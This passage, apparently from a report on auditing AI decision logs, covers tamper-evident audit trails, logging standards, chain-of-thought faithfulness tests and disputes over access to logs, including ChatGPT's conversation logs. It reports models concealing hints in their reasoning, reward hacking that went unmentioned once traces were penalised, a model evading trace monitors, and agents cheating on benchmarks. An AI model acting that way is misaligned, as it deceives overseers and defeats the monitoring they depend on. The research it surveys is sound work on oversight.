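|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 × 12 + 3 × 11 = 117 | 17 |
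| 2 | 30 | 7 × 30 + 3 × 17 = 261 | 61 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 × 8 + 3 × 61 = 239 | 39 |

Suppose someone later changes the loan in entry 2 from 30 to 20. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 20 + 3 × 17 = 191, so the hash should be 91, but the log has 61. If the forger replaces the 61 with 91, entry 3 no longer matches, because 7 × 8 + 3 × 91 = 329, so its hash should be 29, but the log has 39. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate the hash of every later entry.

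Someone who controls the whole log can do that. The new chain of 17, 91 and 29 is consistent, and so is the original chain with entry 3 removed. An auditor can detect these changes only by comparing the log with a copy of the last hash, 39, kept by somebody else. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures and lodging evidence of the log with an outside timestamping service. The formula also matters, because under the toy one a loan of €130,000 in entry 2 would also give 61. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that have the same hash.

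Checking the chain against an outside copy of its last hash proves that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the entries up to that point since the copy was made. It does not prove that an entry was true when it was logged. If the bank's software had wrongly logged the credit file with Keller's own date of birth, the hashes would still match. Nor does it prove that the log is complete, because a decision that the software never logged leaves no gap in the chain. To find missing entries, the bank could compare the number of logged refusals with the number of refusal letters it sent.

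### Designs and standards

Most of Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail records events over the life of a system. Each record has an event ID, a time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The events include training runs, tests and changes to the live configuration. The log also holds people's approvals, along with any waivers of normal controls and the reasons for them. A reviewer could use the log to see who approved prompt version 12.

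Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail records much less detail about single decisions. To protect privacy, the sample software stores hashes of each request and response, the time taken and, optionally, a short preview. An auditor could use the hashes to confirm that a copy of Keller's application kept elsewhere was genuine, but nobody can recover a date of birth from a hash. The design allows for pointers to fuller logs with tighter access, and a reviewer would need those logs to find the wrong credit file. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their trail shows the order of events but not what caused them.

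Logs designed for agents record more of each run. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of corporate security, lists the data and tools the model accessed, handoffs between AI tools, errors and human intervention. The log can also include plans the agent considered and rejected, and software can turn the same record into a plain list of actions for the user. The article also lists "model reasoning", defined as how the model made its decision. A log cannot record that directly for a language model, but it can hold the trace and the evidence the model retrieved, and a reviewer has to infer how the model made its decision.

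The bank would want both kinds of log. It could use the record of the run to see that the search left out the date of birth, and the audit trail to find out when that version of the search went live and so which earlier decisions it should recheck.

Technical standards for these fields are still being developed. The main international one is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the international text 2026 and lists the European version as a final draft. A companion European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is further behind. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for May 2027.

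The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 put to a vote (ISO/IEC, 2025) suggests that a log entry contain a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, signs of bias and human interventions can all trigger an entry. Most of these are signs of trouble, and a right answer reached through wrong reasoning may produce none of them. User requests and their outcomes can also trigger an entry, so ordinary decisions like Keller's can be logged. But organisations choose which events to log according to risk, and the draft acknowledges that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that under EU law the provider sets the level of detail.

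OpenTelemetry deals with the narrower problem of standardizing field names, so that one tool can read another's logs. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, recent versions of OpenTelemetry's AI conventions added details of tool calls, then document retrieval, then reasoning tokens. The project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were still marked as in development and had no official release there by 21 August. Field names have already changed once, so a deployer should record which version of the conventions each log follows.

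### How record-keeping changes the work

People also adapt to what a log records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) starts from a 1993 theory by Philip Agre. To track an activity by computer, an organisation has to break it into units that can be stored. Whatever does not fit those units drops out of the record, and people begin to arrange their work around them. The paper describes employers who used badge taps to check office attendance. Some employees tapped in and went home, and Amazon responded by requiring visits to last at least two hours.

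In a survey of 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, 87% said their organisation records information about its system automatically, and 47% said it keeps some records by hand. Only 15% thought it was failing to record something it should. In 22% of the responses, employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, often by taking more care. In 23%, employees had tried to resist or evade it. One respondent described people changing data in bulk to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit. A hash chain would preserve both changes if the software logged them, but it would not help with an entry that somebody made late, worded too favourably or left out.

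The percentages are rough, since the respondents came from an online panel and most had five years' experience or less. The survey also did not measure whether people neglected unrecorded work in favour of recorded work, so that part of the argument rests on Agre's theory and on examples like the badge taps.

It is still plausible for loan reviews. The officer's click and the nine seconds are easy to log, but the officer's reasons are not. If the bank judged its officers by clicks, they could click without reading the file, and if it judged them by reading time, some would leave the file open while they did something else. A compulsory comment box might do no better, because the officer could copy "recent default" from the recommendation. A requirement to enter the date of birth shown on the credit file would be harder to meet without looking, and in Keller's case it would have drawn attention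 to the mismatch.

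## Whether the recorded reasoning produced the answer

The agent's reasoning trace for Anna Keller's application was wrong, but it correctly recorded what the agent had relied on, a default in a credit file. Suppose instead that a sales assistant had typed "probably a decline" into a comment box on her application, and the agent refused her because of the comment. The trace might still have contained a correct affordability calculation and concluded that the policy requires refusal. The refusal would be right and every written step true, so a reviewer would find nothing to flag. But the agent might refuse the next applicant with such a comment even if that person could afford the loan.

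*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what actually determined the answer. A faithful trace can still contain wrong steps, as Keller's original did, and the trace in this variation is unfaithful even though its steps are correct. A model might also calculate 15% of 80 correctly inside its network but write "80 × 0.2 = 12". Anyone who flags that trace has found a real error in the text, but not necessarily in the process that produced the answer.

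These mismatches are possible because a language model's written steps are only part of its computation. The model produces each token through a very large calculation that it does not write down. That calculation uses the earlier steps of the trace and everything else in the input, including the comment box. Researchers cannot directly observe which of these affected the answer, so most tests of faithfulness change part of the trace or the input and check whether the answer changes too.

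### The hint test

In the most common test, a researcher asks a model some multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with a hint that points to one of the options. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, give the example "A Stanford professor believes the answer is A". If the model switches its answer to A, the hint probably caused the switch, so a trace that argues for A on other grounds, without mentioning the professor, is probably unfaithful.

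Some answers would have moved anyway, because models pick their words partly at random. The researcher can estimate how many by asking the questions again without the hint. The share of hint-driven answers whose traces acknowledge the hint is then

disclosure rate = *M* / (*H* − *R*)

where *H* is the number of answers that moved to the hinted option, *R* is the number that would have moved there by chance, and *M* is the number of traces that mention relying on the hint.

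Researchers often use misleading hints because a sudden wrong answer is easy to attribute to the hint. For a decision log, a hint that points to the correct answer is more worrying. For example, researchers might retest a model on 1,000 questions it has answered wrongly, adding to each a line saying that an examiner's notes give the answer as C, the correct option. Suppose the model now gets 400 right, but gets only 40 right by chance when asked again without the notes. The notes then account for about 360 of the 400 correct answers. If the model mentions relying on the notes in 108 traces, the disclosure rate is 108 / (400 − 40), or 30%.

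A log of the hinted run would contain 400 right answers, 292 of them with traces that do not mention the notes. If the model mentions the notes only where they changed its answer, about 252 of those 292 answers (86%) were right only because of the notes. The traces might all contain plausible arguments for C, and a reviewer could not pick out the 40 answers that the model reached without the notes' help.

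The test can only detect the influence that the researcher planted. A model that always acknowledged an examiner's notes could still fail to mention that it relied on the length of the answer options or on an applicant's postcode.

### What the hint tests have found

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. The text shifted the models' answers significantly, but the traces did not mention it (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026). Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found the same problem in reasoning models, which write a long trace before the answer that users see. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes some cases in which a reasoning model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although a hint in it had demonstrably affected the model's answer.

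*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives more recent figures from 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers looked for an acknowledgement of the hint in the trace and, separately, in the visible answer.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
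| Trace and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The paper reports three of these figures, and the fourth, "trace and answer", is what remains after subtracting them. Someone who read the traces could have learned of the hint in about 88% of the cases, compared with 33% for someone who read only the answers. The gap varied a great deal, and for some combinations of model and hint, more than 90% of cases had an acknowledgement in the trace but not in the answer.

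Figures like the 88% rate depend heavily on who or what decides whether a trace has acknowledged a hint. A trace might read "the notes favour C, but I will work it out independently" and then arrive at C by a weak argument. It mentions the notes but denies their influence, so it could be classified either way. *Lie to Me* (2026) classified the same reasoning-model outputs in two ways. A Claude Sonnet model acting as judge rated 69.7% of them faithful overall, while software that combined text-matching rules with another language model rated 82.6% faithful. For sycophancy hints, in which somebody's opinion points to an answer, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Both methods ranked the models in the same order, so a deployer could reasonably use a hint test to compare two models with one classifier, but should not put much weight on the absolute number.

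Hints of this kind are also somewhat artificial. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studied a task closer to ordinary work, judging sources. The models responded to whether a source was written in the style of a careful study but not to whether its statistics were possible. The paper tested four models with written reasoning switched on and off. In both modes, every model's scores for sources with impossible statistics stayed within 0.03 of its scores for sources with valid ones. So the weakness was there before the model wrote any reasoning, and writing the reasoning did not correct it. An agent that retrieves documents for a lending or medical decision could have the same weakness, and a reviewer would have to open the documents to find it.

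*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test can wrongly class a trace as unfaithful, because steps that never mention the hint may still have helped produce the answer. To check, the researchers took traces that the test had classed as unfaithful, replaced each whole trace with three dots, and asked the model for the answer again. A trace scored 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it stayed the same.

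A changed answer is evidence that the model was using its trace, though with random sampling a single change could also be chance. The trace may still be incomplete. In the variation on Keller's case, deleting the affordability calculation might well change the agent's answer, but a reviewer would still need to know about the comment box. The disagreement is largely about what "faithful" should mean. For someone looking for right answers with wrong reasons, a trace that omits an important influence is a problem even if the rest of it helped produce the answer.

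### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

Other tests change the trace but keep the question the same. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters. They gave the model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences.

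Lanham and colleagues began by cutting each trace short. They asked the model for its answer with no trace, then with only the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on. If the model gives the same answer with no trace as with the full one, the answer was probably fixed before the model wrote anything, and the trace is a justification added afterwards, which they call post-hoc reasoning. Such a justification may still describe the real reasons, but nothing ensures that it does.

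They scored each set of questions by plotting how often the shortened trace gave the original answer and measuring the area above the curve. Suppose a four-sentence trace gives the original answer 40% of the time with no sentences kept, then 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% as each sentence is added back. The shortfalls from 100% are 60, 50, 40, 20 and 0 points. If straight lines join the points on the curve, the average shortfall along the trace is 35 points, which gives a score of 0.35. A score of 0 would mean that cutting the trace never changed the answer.

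Next, the researchers had another model rewrite one sentence of the trace so that it contained a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question said that 30% of an invented people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. The altered trace had 20% instead of 24%, and the model then calculated 6%, found that this was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The altered trace led it to a wrong answer, so it was using the trace. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might have ignored the trace or might have noticed the mistake and recovered.

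The results differed widely between the sets of questions. These are four of the eight:

| Questions | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Score for cutting | Score for inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

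On ARC Easy, the model answered 96% of the questions correctly without writing anything, and cutting or corrupting the trace made little difference. An error in one of those traces would usually be a flaw in the explanation of an answer the model already had. On AQuA, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On LogiQA, the traces also changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag they lowered it.

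In the third test, the researchers checked whether a trace's wording could encode information that a human reader would miss. Another model paraphrased the beginning of each trace, and the original model wrote the rest. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that it depended on the meaning of the steps rather than their exact phrasing. Finally, the researchers replaced the traces with rows of dots to see whether the benefit came only from the extra computation that comes with more text. Accuracy did not rise, and on some sets it fell slightly.

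These experiments are old and used a model that wasn't trained to reason at length, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. On most tasks, though, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning than smaller ones, perhaps because they could answer without it. If so, a trace from this year's model may be weaker evidence than one from last year's, even on the same task.

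When a trace contains an error, a further question is whether the model could have recognised it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) took traces in which people had confirmed clearly illogical steps and asked the same models, in a separate session, to look for such steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found one in each of its 13 confirmed cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in both of its two. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reported an illogical step in 40 of the 56 other questions, where nobody had confirmed one. At that rate, it would probably have flagged most of the 13 anyway. Finding an error afterwards also doesn't show that the model recognised it while writing the trace.

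### When training puts pressure on the trace

All of these tests assume that nobody has tried to improve the trace. Once developers reward or punish what a model writes in its trace, the trace may change while the behaviour stays the same. Google estimated the size of this effect in its Gemini 4 Argon safety report.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning and was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

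The 36.4% is a share of the hacks, not of all the model's solutions. If the model had started with 100 shortcuts per 1,000 solutions, and shortcuts had risen by 26%, as the telltale features did, the total would have reached 126. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while acknowledged ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop in hacking vocabulary would therefore greatly overstate the fall in acknowledged shortcuts, and anyone who took it for a fall in all shortcuts would have missed that the total rose.

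In a comparable Google run, the written reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, and not just longer training. The result also agrees with an earlier OpenAI experiment. According to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a reasoning model that often wrote openly about its plans, including "Let's hack". When they penalised such thoughts, the model kept exploiting shortcuts but stopped writing about them.

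The same thing could happen to a deployer that doesn't train models. Suppose the bank compares two versions of its loan agent by counting the traces that mention a shortcut, and puts the version with fewer into service. That version may take fewer shortcuts, or it may just mention them less often. If the bank does this for every update, or rewrites its prompts until the complaints about traces stop, it is selecting for traces that don't mention shortcuts, which has much the same effect as a penalty. It would do better to count shortcuts from tool calls, results and tests, and to use the traces to find cases to investigate. It should not penalize a system more for a shortcut the trace acknowledges than for one it omits, or the acknowledgements will gradually disappear from the log.

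Google's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, says that "we avoid training directly against our monitors", in order to preserve the monitoring of reasoning traces. Google does use the monitors' findings to fix training environments that have exploitable loopholes. These fixes remove the opportunity for a shortcut without putting pressure on how the model writes about it.

Siegel and Turpin describe a different remedy, which is to train the model to acknowledge the cues that influence it. They report that standard models did not disclose their use of such cues in the vast majority of cases, whereas models with the extra training almost always did. The extra training did not stop the models from exploiting the cues. That may be acceptable for a log, since a reviewer can act on an acknowledged shortcut. The training would be less useful if a model learned to mention every suspicious-looking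 cue, including those that had no effect, because reviewers would then have many false alarms to read.

### Raw reasoning and summaries

The "reasoning" stored in a log may not be the model's trace. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can record every token of the trace. If it uses a provider's model over the internet, it can record only what the provider sends, which may be a summary or nothing.

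Access to a model's reasoning varies by provider and by model. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used a smaller model to summarise the longer reasoning traces, which it put at around 5% of the total. The software developer Simon Willison concluded from this figure that users mostly saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has been more restrictive, even towards the government tester AISI, which had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it did not have full access to their reasoning. AISI could, however, quote raw traces from GPT-5.6 Sol.

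The trace may omit what determined the answer, and a summary may also omit what the trace contained. A single sentence about an examiner's notes, in the middle of several pages of working, is the sort of detail that a short summary would drop. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the acknowledgement appeared only in the trace in more than half of the cases, which suggests how much a summary could lose. A deployer that receives only the summary also cannot cut, corrupt or paraphrase the trace, so it cannot run most of Lanham and colleagues' tests.

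Even with full access, a reviewer may find no reasoning to read. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write for each action, if any, and AISI found that it rarely wrote any for the specific action that counted as cheating. The models AISI tested often did not mention their cheating in their traces. A log entry should therefore record whether its reasoning field holds a raw trace, a summary, or nothing because the model wrote nothing. Otherwise a reviewer could easily mistake a missing trace for one that showed no problems.

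### When a trace is good evidence

Traces still have some value. Shah and Farquhar (2026), who work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, think in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the field was for a time too ready to dismiss them. They accept that traces are frequently unfaithful, but say that this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model does not need the written steps. On a task that is too hard to do without those steps, the model has to write its intermediate results in the trace. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this well, since the traces mattered most in algebra, where the model did badly without them, and least in school science, where it hardly needed them.

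Shah and Farquhar acknowledge that the argument implies only that the necessary information is somewhere in the trace, not that a person could understand it. In practice, models mostly write traces in ordinary language because they learned from text that people wrote. The argument also doesn't cover hard tasks that a shortcut makes easy. A model may be unable to solve a physics problem without written steps, but if it has found the right answer online, it needs no steps, and the argument gives no assurance that the working in its trace is genuine.

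A second reason to take traces seriously is that most models are bad at controlling them. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers told models to follow a restriction while reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" when working on a genetics question. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 0.3% of 10,000-character traces. Other models ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10%. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

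A model with so little control over its trace would find it hard to disguise a plan on purpose, but some models have more control. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its traces better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not exist yet. According to thezvi's reading of Google's report, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its traces when it has a reason to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. A model can also leave something out without having this control. In the hint tests, many traces omitted the hint even though nobody had told the models to conceal it.

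How useful a trace is depends on the decision. In a long investigation that combines dozens of findings, the trace probably contains much of what produced the conclusion, and a reviewer who finds a false step there has good reason to flag it. Keller's application needed one addition, one division and a look at a credit file. A current model could reach that decision before writing any reasoning, and most routine decisions about loans and job applicants are closer in difficulty to hers than to a competition proof. For those decisions, the date of birth in the tool result is better evidence than anything in the reasoning field.

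## Who can see the logs

The second date of birth exposes the mistake in Anna Keller's refusal, but only to somebody who can open the log entry. An organisation can share its logs in four main ways:

| Arrangement | Who can flag a decision | What they can find | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user sees their own log | The person the decision affects | False facts about themselves, evidence that should not matter | Other people's cases |
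| Only the deployer sees the logs | Its staff and any automated reviewers it runs | Patterns across all its decisions | Facts that only the user knows |
| Vetted outsiders get restricted access | Approved auditors, researchers or opposing lawyers | Single errors and patterns within the agreed sample | Anything the holder kept out of the sample |
| Anyone can read the logs | Anyone | Whatever the published version contains | Anything the publisher removed first |

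### The applicant and the bank

Keller would find the error faster than anyone at the bank, because she knows her birthday and that she has never defaulted, whereas the loan officer has to think of comparing two dates. She might not need the log, because the reason the bank gives her, a recent default, is false. She would need it in the variation where the agent followed a sales assistant's comment and then wrote a correct affordability calculation. The bank would then give her a true reason, and only the comment field would make her suspicious. A legally required explanation might leave that field out.

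She could not tell from her own entry whether the agent had mixed up other people too. Suppose the bank refuses 600 applicants in a year for a recent default, and in 12 cases the agent has read a stranger's credit file. Each of the 12 sees one odd entry. Even if they all complain, the bank could correct each case separately and still not discover that the search leaves out the date of birth. With access to all 600 entries, its staff could use a single query to compare the two dates of birth in each.

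So the bank is in the best position to find the fault, but it has little reason to look while the refusals are right. Some organisations do search their own logs. CAISI built a tool to look for cheating in its past test transcripts, and that search produced the figures on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified given earlier. Outsiders learned of the shortcuts because CAISI chose to search and publish. CAISI also encourages other evaluators to explain how they reviewed their transcripts when they report results. That would help readers judge how thorough a search was, but readers would still have to trust the evaluator about what it found.

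### Published benchmark logs

Benchmarks are the clearest case of outside review, because their logs contain few personal details and some organisers publish them. Kirgis and colleagues report that SWE-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which test agents on software and command-line tasks, have begun to release logs alongside scores. For their own survey of problems in agent tests, they began by closely reading hundreds of public logs, including some from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The shortcuts they list include writing the expected answer directly into the agent's code, and reading a figure from a text file when the task was to reproduce it by running scripts.

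*Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports cheating in at least 28 submissions across nine benchmarks. It distinguishes cases where the software around the model leaked the answer from cases where the model took a shortcut itself. For example, a developer's software might load notes that contain the solution into the model's instructions before each task. The model would then submit the right result without trying to cheat. Replacing the model would not fix this leak, because the next model would receive the same notes. A model that searches the web for the solution has taken the shortcut itself, and may do so again in different software.

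A reviewer can tell an honest run from one that used the leaked solution only if the published log includes everything the model received. If a developer published the actions but not the instructions, reviewers would not see the leaked solution, and the runs might look like quick and competent work. The count of 28 can't be converted to a rate without knowing how many submissions the search covered, and one affected submission can contain many honest runs.

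Publishing the logs also lets other people check an accusation. A developer who thinks a reviewer has mistaken ordinary research for cheating can point to the same lines the reviewer cited. In a private audit, only the auditor has seen the evidence, so readers have to choose whom to believe.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Records from systems in everyday use are harder to publish because they concern real people. The EU's Digital Services Act shows how much information can be lost when a law requires publication but protects personal data. Under the Act, a platform that removes or restricts a user's post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules must normally send that user a *statement of reasons*. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts the platform relied on, the law or rule it applied, any use of automated tools to detect the post or make the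 decision, and the ways to appeal. All but the smallest platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to the European Commission, which has published them in the DSA Transparency Database since September 2023.

In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted to the database in its first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X. They also found that the platforms had only partly followed the database's structure, which did not fully suit what they had to report.

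Outsiders can therefore use the database to catch a platform that contradicts itself or to compare how much platforms automate, but they can seldom use it to find a correct removal made for the wrong reason. Suppose a platform's software removes a post that promotes a fake investment. The software may have detected the false promise of guaranteed profit, or it may remove most posts that mention cryptocurrency in a particular language. The platform can file the same record in either case: a scam, found by automated means and removed by an automated decision.

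Standard categories make millions of records comparable, but they describe the rule a post broke, not the evidence that led the software to flag it. The platform can add an explanation in its own words, but it can use the same stock sentence for every scam. To check the software's reasoning, a reviewer would need the post, the software's score and perhaps similar posts that it left alone. The database does not contain the post, and although the person who wrote it has a copy, a scammer is unlikely to report that the platform flagged a scam for the wrong reason.

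### Objections to disclosure

Privacy is the most serious objection. The log entry that would help Keller contains another woman's date of birth and default, so showing Keller the whole entry would reveal a stranger's debts. Chat logs are worse, because people tell chatbots about their health and about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to appear in a log. The bank can partly address the objection by hiding some fields and limiting who sees the rest, but either measure may keep a reviewer from seeing the evidence they need.

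Companies also regard prompts, policies and fraud checks as trade secrets, and publishing them could help dishonest applicants as well as competitors. If people learned that the bank's agent checks loans above €15,000 more closely, some would apply for €14,900. Much of what a reviewer needs is less sensitive. For example, a competitor would learn nothing about how the bank lends from two dates of birth. A reviewer may also need the agent's instructions, which are more sensitive, but the bank could show them to auditors who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

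Language model providers also worry about distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the reasoning traces of a better one. This gives them a reason to send customers summaries instead of raw traces. But tool calls and their results contain little of the model's own reasoning, so a provider could disclose those and withhold the trace. A reviewer would lose almost no evidence about a decision like Keller's, but would lose most of the evidence about a long mathematical solution. In that case, the provider would have to let selected people read the trace under limits on copying.

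Publishing a test's logs can also spoil the test, because the logs contain the questions and often the answers, which later models may learn in training or find online. Besides the agents that looked up solutions to hacking challenges, Kirgis and colleagues cite web-browsing agents that went to the site hosting the benchmark's dataset. An organiser can hold the logs back until it retires the tasks, or publish logs for some tasks and keep the others private. But while logs are held back, people choose agents by scores that no outsider has checked.

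### What redaction, summaries and restricted access remove

If the bank redacts the other woman's date of birth, Keller can still see a default in June 2025 and know that it is not hers. An outside auditor, who does not know Keller, would have nothing to compare. The bank could instead replace every date of birth with a code, always using the same code for the same date. The auditor might see K7 on the application and R2 on the credit file, and would know that the dates differ without learning either.

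The bank would have to generate the codes with a secret key. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so if the bank used an ordinary hash, anyone who knew the formula could calculate the code for every possible date of birth and find the one that matched Keller's. Codes also work only for fields that someone foresaw would matter. If the bank coded dates of birth but deleted free text, it would lose the sales assistant's comment.

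An aggregate summary removes individual cases. The bank might publish that it refused 5,000 applications last year, 600 of them for a recent default, and that 98% of all refusals were correct under its policy. Keller's refusal would count towards the 98%. The summary could also show that the dates of birth failed to match in 12 cases, but only someone who already suspected the fault would think to count them. Summaries are better for tracking a known problem than for finding a new one.

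Access restrictions can limit what reviewers do with records, even when the records are complete. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles in AI systems, and other publishers later brought similar cases. To inspect OpenAI's training data, their lawyers and experts had to travel to a room in San Francisco and use laptops that OpenAI provided. In a motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) report nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running.

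In November 2024 they also reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says instead that a change the newspaper had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, that no data was lost, and that the newspaper only had to run its searches again. Whichever account is right, the experts were working on machines that the company under review controlled. An auditor in that position cannot easily use a method the company dislikes or let another expert repeat the work.

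### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The same lawsuit led to a long fight over users' conversations with ChatGPT. It concerns copyright, not faulty reasoning, but the publishers, like someone reviewing right answers, want to know where an answer came from. ChatGPT can answer a question about the news by repeating an article from its training data or by retrieving one from the web. The conversation logs are the main evidence of how often it does either, and OpenAI was deleting some of them, partly because users had asked it to.

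On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until further notice (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). She noted that the court had first heard about the deletions in January. OpenAI objected in June that the order ignored the privacy decisions of its hundreds of millions of users (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, 2025).

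District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the remaining chats would understate how often users did this. Suppose ChatGPT copies an article in 10,000 of a million conversations, or 1%. If users delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest, 5,000 of the remaining 896,000 conversations contain copying, or less than 0.6%.

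The order also kept chats that people with no connection to the lawsuit had deleted for unrelated reasons. OpenAI says it fought the requirement and restored users' control over their chats. A smaller random sample, drawn before users delete anything, would preserve the true rate and affect fewer people, though it would still include some chats that users wanted deleted.

Stored logs can also be unusable. OpenAI keeps conversations in searchable form for about 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The News Plaintiffs say this compression made tens of billions of conversations unsearchable. They also say OpenAI told them it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its logs.

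The publishers asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, then agreed to start with the 20 million that OpenAI proposed. OpenAI later argued that it should search those 20 million itself and hand over only the relevant ones. Judge Wang rejected this, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The ruling matters for any outside review because, if OpenAI had made the selection, the publishers could not have examined the conversations its search missed.

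The National Law Review reports that Judge Wang was satisfied on privacy because the parties had cut the number of conversations from tens of billions to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the publishers could use the material. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* criticised the belief that removing such details keeps chats private. The criticism has some force, since a person who describes their job, their town and a rare illness may be recognisable without a name. The court order would still limit what the lawyers could do with that knowledge.

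OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang put the number of conversations at 15.4 million, an average of over 1,200 redactions in each. She called the data "unusable". According to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026), she also called the amount of redaction "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work and redact less. A new version arrived on 22 January, a week before the publishers' deadline for gathering evidence. According to the News Plaintiffs, it still hid many of their names and web domains. Those were obvious search terms, so the redactions did the same damage as hiding the date of birth from Keller's auditor.

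The News Plaintiffs also dispute that the sample was representative. They say that OpenAI had deleted more than a million of the selected conversations and substituted others, and that it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the resulting sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT retrieved web pages. A random sample is much less useful if the replacement records differ from the originals.

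In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations that predate its filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered and anonymous. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI had stripped personal details from 78 million conversations by June 2023 for its own tests, but later told the court that searching its logs would require a costly new system.

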